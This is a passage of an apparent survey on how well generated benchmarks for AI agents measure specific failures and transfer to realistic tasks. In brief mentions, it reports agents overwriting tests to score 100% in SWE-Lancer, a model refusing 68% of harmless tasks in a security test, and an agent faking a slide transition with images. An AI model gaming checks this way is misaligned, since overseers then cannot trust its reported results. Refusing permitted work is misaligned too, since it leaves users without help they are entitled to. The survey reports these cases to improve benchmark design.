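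PrimBench groups its alterations into 29 families, and its catalogue lists two abilities for ten of them. For example, it lists temporary server errors under both patience and backtracking, although patience means trying again and backtracking means trying something else. Keeping the rest of the task fixed ensures that the alteration caused the lower score, but more than one ability may still be involved. To isolate one ability, the tester would need a second alteration that strains it in a different way, or an intervention such as telling the agent that a click had failed.

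*AgentCE-Bench* aims more modestly to separate a task's length from its difficulty. The agent fills gaps in a timetable or similar plan, choosing from 25 candidates for each gap. Some candidates break a rule for that gap, such as a maximum price. Decoys satisfy that rule but make the whole plan break a limit, such as a maximum total cost. Testers set the length by the number of gaps and the difficulty by the number of decoys. Adding gaps without decoys made agents take more steps, and adding decoys to tasks with 15 gaps lowered their scores. Testers can therefore tell whether an agent struggles with long plans or with misleading choices, which a mixed set of tasks would not show.

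However, the two settings are not fully independent. The generator divides a fixed number of decoys among the gaps, so adding gaps leaves fewer decoys in each. An agent can also solve a single-gap task by trying all 25 candidates, because one tool reports whether the finished plan meets the limits. Three gaps have 15,625 combinations, so the longer task needs a different method as well as more steps.

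Varying two settings also leaves few tasks for each combination. *AgentCE-Bench* has 324 tasks covering 54 combinations of length and difficulty, or six tasks for each. When a model scores near 50% on one combination, the standard error is about 20 points, so only the broad trends are reliable.

### Patterns left by the generator

Fresh names and numbers prevent a model from memorizing particular answers, but a model can still learn how the generator works. *AgentCE-Bench* keeps its search for decoys manageable by mainly targeting upper limits such as total price. An agent might therefore avoid many decoys by choosing cheap options, without adding up the plan's prices. In ToolFailBench's traps, always trusting the tool is the right policy, and in Zhang and colleagues' schedules, a tool that has failed four times in a row never recovers.

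Such patterns matter most if developers train models on tasks from the same generator, because a higher score could then mean that the model has learned the pattern and not the skill. Testers can check for this by changing the pattern in a separate set of tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did when they let the tool recover after five failures. They can also write a short program that follows only the suspected shortcut, such as always choosing the cheapest candidate. If the program scores well, a language model could also score well using the same shortcut.

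### What general audits found

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a program that does nothing on the airline tasks of *τ-bench*, the widely used predecessor of *τ²-Bench*. It passed 38% of them, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for changes that the airline's policy forbids, and an agent passes these tasks if the database stays the same, so a program can pass them by doing nothing. MANTRA and AgentOrca avoid this problem where they also require the agent to look up the relevant facts.

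The reverse error is also possible. In *AgentAtlas*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best of the eight models at choosing whether to act, ask, refuse or take some other course, but it refused 68% of the harmless tasks in a separate security test. Tests of caution therefore need controls too.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity (an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the intended ability) and outcome validity (a positive result means the agent succeeded). Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, agents could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, and one agent's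 score on that section was 28 points too low.

Scoring rules applied to logs also produced errors. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, counted one type of attack as successful if the word "SLEEP" appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run. This raised the measured success rate by 32.5 points. The checklist recommends writing an automatic solver to prove that tasks are possible, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and investigating odd results in trial runs. Generated tasks satisfy some of these requirements easily, because their data doesn't change and their solutions are known when they are generated. But a benchmark meant to isolate a fault must also ensure that only agents with that fault fail. Most of the rival explanations in the opening table are ways an agent without the fault could still fail.

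*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined more generally whether benchmarks measure what they are said to measure (construct validity). It used 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but only 53.4% gave evidence that it did so, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

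One of their eight recommendations is to measure only the intended ability. If a task requires a strict format, for example, the tester should check that format separately or allow another attempt. This would help with the running totals, where malformed answers counted as mistakes, and with models that appear to skip tools because the harness can't parse their calls.

Newer work has begun to apply such advice. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) checks its own benchmark against the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses language models to compare the parts of a benchmark with each other, and finds weaknesses in two prominent agent benchmarks that people had already reviewed. A person should confirm the findings of such an audit, because models often misidentified where errors occurred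 in traces.

ScrambleToolBench runs 20 episodes per condition, so a completion rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. That sample is large enough to establish that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse when the names were scrambled, falling from 100% to 60%, but not to tell whether timeouts (50%) or time windows (40%) hurt it more.

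## Whether the results carry over to realistic tasks

An agent that mixes up the outputs of functions with names like "func_yep" might still handle an ordinary accounts database well. The claim that a result from generated tasks carries over can mean that the same failure occurs in realistic work, that models rank in the same order on both kinds of task, or that a remedy found on generated tasks helps elsewhere. Each claim needs its own evidence, because all models might lose track of values in real office work but rank in an order that no generated test predicts. The evidence is strongest for recurring failures and weakest for remedies.

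### Failures on recorded tool servers

Many agents now use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had agents pursue goals on 121 live MCP servers, covering subjects such as law, share prices and weather, and turned successful runs into tasks. Each task has a list of checkpoints, which are tool calls that must succeed or values that must appear. An agent passes if it meets every checkpoint by any route the recording allows.

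They then ran 24 models three times on each of 750 tasks, for 54,000 runs in all. These runs used recordings of the servers because the live servers change too quickly for a fair comparison. Kamiński and colleagues repeated old calls on the live servers, and of the 938 that went through, only 33% returned the same result as before.

A task counts as solved if all three attempts pass. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. Across all models, the solve rate fell from 39% on tasks needing a chain of one or two tools to 13% on tasks needing five or more. FuncBenchGen showed a similar decline with chain length.

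Of the checkpoints that agents failed to meet, 49% were labeled "incomplete aggregation", 32% involved a required tool that the agent never called, and 18% involved wrong arguments. Only 1.5% came from calling the right tool on the wrong server. These are shares of unmet checkpoints, not failed runs, so a run that misses five checkpoints counts five times. Missing calls were also common in MANTRA, although some of the agents counted in the 32% may have used a suitable tool that the task didn't list.

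The largest label, incomplete aggregation, covers more than its name suggests, because it applies whenever a required value or phrase does not appear. In one example, an agent has to compare the finances of Apple, Microsoft and Google, and the last checkpoint requires its final message to contain the three names and the words "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet". An agent that met the other checkpoints and used those words would pass even if its comparison was wrong, while an agent that compared the companies correctly but wrote "accounts" instead of "balance sheet" would fail. That failure would be labelled incomplete aggregation, and so would the failure of an agent that skipped the step of fetching a required value. The 49% is therefore good evidence that agents leave work unfinished, but weak evidence that they count or add wrongly.

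Across the 24 models, the rate of incomplete aggregation correlated at −0.98 with the share of tasks solved. Kamiński and colleagues call this rate the strongest predictor of accuracy they measured, but much of the correlation follows from the scoring. A run fails if any checkpoint is unmet, so a model that leaves a value checkpoint unmet in 60% of its runs can pass at most 40%. Any label that covers half of all unmet checkpoints would correlate strongly with accuracy. The share of each model's failures that carry the label would be more informative, because that share need not rise as accuracy falls.

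The scoring program is also strict. In 975 reviews of one model's results, people disagreed with 230 of the 461 failures the program recorded, but with only 26 of the 514 passes. About half of that model's recorded failures may therefore have been acceptable work, and nobody knows how these cases divide among the labels.

Distractors did much less harm here than in FuncBenchGen. Kamiński and colleagues had predicted that irrelevant tools with descriptions similar to the right tool's would produce at least 15 percentage points more wrong-server errors than randomly chosen tools, but the difference was 0.6 points. The two models they tested solved between 55% and 61% of the tasks with each of the six kinds of distractor. Distractors may do more harm in FuncBenchGen because its functions reveal less about their purpose than the names and descriptions of real tools do.

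### Failures with files, databases and desktop software

Irrelevant data misled agents more than irrelevant tools did. In one KAMI scenario that Roig examined, the agent must find the revenue from certain sales in a database with six tables, three of which it doesn't need. The column of order amounts already contains the revenue. But in 10 of 30 runs, DeepSeek V3.1 multiplied the order amount by a base price from an unneeded table, and the other two models made the same mistake in some runs.

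Roig sorted the failures in the 900 traces into four recurring kinds. Agents acted before checking, for example by guessing the names of database columns. When something was missing, they substituted something similar. They were misled by irrelevant data, and they broke down after repeated errors or after copying large blocks of data into their code. Several of these resemble the failures that generated tests isolate. Granite 4 Small, the weakest of the three models, often read a data file and estimated the total instead of using its Python tool. In one case it answered 305,460 when the correct total was over 920,000.

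KAMI also generates its tasks from templates, so the 900 traces are not independent evidence from real work. All three models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning. The traces do show that the failures persist when tools have ordinary names and the agent has to decide for itself how to work through ordinary files.

The tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) are closer to everyday work. It has 108 tasks on a desktop computer, with copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. One task is to file a travel expense claim, using a guide to the company's rules, receipts in an inbox, bank records and an earlier claim. The best agent in June 2026, based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

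Its designers identified ten kinds of difficulty and examined runs from three models. For each difficulty, they used one of three labels: the agent handled it, the agent failed because of it, or the agent never reached it or failed for another reason. This prevents the common mistake of blaming a failure on the hardest part of a task when the agent went wrong earlier. The models did worst when they had to infer unstated information, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or notice that something had changed.

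A separate reading of the traces found five types of failure but did not record how often each occurred. Agents missed or lost information, skipped checks before submitting their work, and forgot details they had gathered early on, all of which have clear counterparts in generated tests. They also clicked where a moving pop-up had been, and lacked the specialist knowledge to edit video or rebuild a part from an engineering drawing. Neither of these last two failures could occur in most generated tests, where the environment changes only when the agent acts and every result arrives as text.

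The closest realistic counterparts to the isolated failures are these:

| Failure in generated tasks | Closest realistic case | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a required call | 32% of unmet checkpoints in DynamicMCPBench | Good, though some agents may have used an unlisted tool |
| Using an outdated value | An OSWorld 2.0 agent followed a purchasing rule after a chat message had replaced it | Good, but a selected example |
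| Counting or adding wrongly | Granite 4 Small estimated totals in KAMI | Good, but KAMI is also generated |
| Calling on without progress | Granite 4 Small made 19 failed attempts to correct a badly formatted call in KAMI | Partial, since it received an error message each time |
| Passing without doing the task | GPT-5.5 imitated a slide transition with a series of images in OSWorld 2.0 | Weak, since it may have been trying to satisfy the user |
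| Failing to relearn tools after their names move | None | None |

Roig and *OSWORLD 2.0* also describe agents that proceed without information the task requires, a failure that none of the eight main designs centres on. In Roig's tests, when a requested company was not in the database, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes used figures for a company with a similar name. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application for an immigration document instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. A generator could easily produce such tasks by deleting one record, with the original task as the control.

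### Whether models rank alike

Oolong allows a direct comparison because it has a realistic half as well as the synthetic one described earlier. Bertsch and colleagues built the realistic half from transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and their counts serve as the correct answers. A typical question is how many rolls an episode contains. In both halves, the models receive the text in their prompts, so the comparison is between generated and natural text and does not cover tool use.

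Some models cannot read the longest inputs. Of those that can, the eight with the best scores over both halves were:

| Model | Synthetic score | Synthetic rank | Realistic score | Realistic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.69 | 1 | 57.93 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 70.75 | 2 | 47.00 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.68 | 3 | 34.55 | 6 |
| o3 | 62.37 | 4 | 36.71 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.18 | 5 | 36.75 | 4 |
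| o4-mini | 56.74 | 6 | 27.13 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.29 | 7 | 52.16 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.73 | 8 | 31.05 | 7 |

A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models, it equals

1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Here S is 42, so the correlation is 1 − 252/504, or 0.50.

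Gemini 2.5 Pro contributes 25 of the 42, and without it the correlation is 0.82. Its output limit is a good explanation for its low synthetic rank. On long synthetic inputs, the model often used up the limit on reasoning, and at 256,000 tokens it returned no answer to 64% of the questions. The averages in the table stop at 128,000 tokens, so that percentage doesn't show how much the limit lowered the score used here. But the model's score fell from 88.13 on the shortest inputs to 25.06 on the longest, the steepest fall of the eight. If we rank the models by their scores on the shortest synthetic inputs alone, where the limit should matter least, the correlation with the realistic scores is 0.76.

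None of these figures is strong evidence. With eight models, two unrelated rankings would still show a correlation of 0.50 or more about one time in nine. Leaving out a model after seeing that it lowers the agreement is also a poor way to measure agreement, even with a good explanation. The correlation over all 15 models that can read every length is 0.78, but several of them score close to zero on the transcripts, and almost any test would separate those from GPT-5.

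Other evidence gives little reason to expect synthetic and realistic results to agree closely. Using their 2024 benchmark *HELMET*, Yen and colleagues found that simple synthetic tests, such as finding one planted fact, poorly predicted how well models handled uses like summarizing long documents. Results from the score-updating probe by Hou and colleagues also agreed only modestly with those from a public tool-calling benchmark.

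Results also differ between realistic domains. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows such as retail and booking that runs every task 20 times. Averaged over those runs, Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, at 66.50%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 59.19%. In one of the five domains, however, Sonnet 4.6 led by nine points, which is about one and a half standard errors and could be chance. The older Claude Opus 4.6 trailed Opus 5 by 12 points in one domain and by more than 57 in another, a difference far too large for chance. Because the rankings differ between domains, no synthetic test could match them in all five.

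*A Matter of TASTE* extended *τ²-Bench* and showed that a high score may not carry over even to new tasks of the same kind. So when a synthetic score and a realistic one disagree, the problem could be in the realistic benchmark.

A diagnostic test should predict how often models show a particular failure, not how they rank overall. The three models that Roig examined scored 58.5%, 74.6% and 92.2% on the whole of KAMI, but in the scenario with three irrelevant tables they succeeded in 19, 19 and 20 of 30 runs. A test of resistance to irrelevant data that ranked these models as equals would be right about that weakness, though it would not show which model is best. Testers could check whether the models that fail such a test most often also show that particular failure most often in realistic traces, but none of the comparisons above does this.

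### Remedies outside their original setting

Researchers have tested a few remedies on new tasks, but seldom on realistic ones. Zhang and colleagues repeated their stopping experiment with fact-checking but kept the simulated tool failures. Restating known values has had mixed results, all on artificial tasks.

Researchers have rarely measured how much performance drops on real material. Sun and colleagues did so for a probe they trained to detect when a model needs a tool. The probe was much less accurate on real search questions than on generated tasks, so a method that relied on it to decide when to allow tools would make many more mistakes on the real questions.

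Prompt changes worked very well in KAMI. Granite 4 Small succeeded in 13 of 30 runs on one database task, and in all 30 when the prompt told it to inspect the database's structure first. On a harder task with six questions, a similar instruction raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 52.92% to 87.50%. That instruction also told the model to answer 0 if a company was missing, the judgment it had been getting wrong. In both cases Roig compared two versions of the same generated task, so the gains show what a prompt can do when its author already knows how the agent fails, which someone deploying the agent would have to learn from its mistakes.

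On the synthetic half of Oolong, giving models the correct labels hardly helped, which suggested that classifying the texts was not the main difficulty. On single transcripts from the realistic half, Bertsch and colleagues supplied comparable background, such as the level of each spell or a description of each type of roll. GPT-5 gained 3.51 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.57. Classification therefore doesn't seem to be the main difficulty with natural text either, although a list of spell levels gives a model less help than a label on every relevant line.

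The benefit of having a program do the counting did not carry over as easily. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on agent logs, a program's counts raised accuracy considerably. Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 run code and search transcripts by keyword, with up to five steps. With one transcript, it scored 16.15 points lower than when it read the text directly, and with two it scored 17.67 points lower. A program can find every entry of a given type in a log because each action has one entry, but players in a conversation may discuss the same spell over many turns, return to it an hour later or decide that it never happened. Exact counting is of little use until the items have been identified, and five keyword searches were a poor way to identify them.

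A higher step limit would let the over-checking agent in the invoice example finish its task, but it did not help GPT-5.5 on desktop tasks. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. It failed for other reasons, such as losing track of constraints and skipping checks. Traces of several models show that they spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from errors and repairing them.

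### What happens when the parts come together

Generated tests usually give the agent the tools it needs, as the main runs of DynamicMCPBench do. Kamiński and colleagues also tried withholding that help on 150 tasks, for which an agent had to work from a catalogue of 1,168 tools. With MiniMax-M3, they could separate the two difficulties this creates:

| What the model was shown | Tasks with every needed tool on view | Success |
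|---|---|---|
| About eight tools, including all the needed ones | 100% | 44.0% |
| All 1,168 tools | 100% | 36.0% |
| The eight tools that best matched the request | 48% | 24.0% |

The model lost eight points from having too many tools to choose from and 20 from failing to find the ones it needed. Three other models lost between 16 and 23 points when a search chose eight tools for them, and the best model lost the most. The gap between the best and worst of the four shrank from 16.7 points to 9.3. A benchmark that supplies the right tools can therefore exaggerate how much the choice of model matters to a company whose agents must find the tools themselves.

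Agents' success rates on realistic tasks do not match the product of their success rates on the parts, which is how the twelve-step example at the start and the horizon formula for running totals predict success. Each task in *OSWORLD 2.0* has about 27 checkpoints, and the best agent's partial score was 54.8%. If it met each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would complete a 27-checkpoint task less than once in ten million attempts, but it completed about one in five tasks. Outcomes at different checkpoints must therefore be correlated, presumably because tasks differ in difficulty and because one misread rule can spoil several later entries.

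Repeated attempts show the same clustering. Qwen3.7-Max passed 58.9% of single attempts in DynamicMCPBench. If every attempt on every task had that chance, it would pass three in a row about 20% of the time, but it did so on 51.2% of the tasks. On most tasks, the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The drop of almost eight points still matters to anyone who needs the same job done every day, and a test that runs each task once would miss it. Generators can produce endless new tasks, which encourages testers to spend their budget on variety. Running fewer tasks several times each would show whether a failure is occasional or happens every time.

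Realistic tasks can be hard for agents for reasons other than length. Agents completed none of the desktop tasks that take a person longer than 163 minutes, which fits the decline in success as generated chains get longer. But of the tasks that a person could finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard. Many of the hard ones required quick reactions to a changing screen or a visual check of the finished product. Lengthening a chain of text-based calls would not reveal these difficulties.
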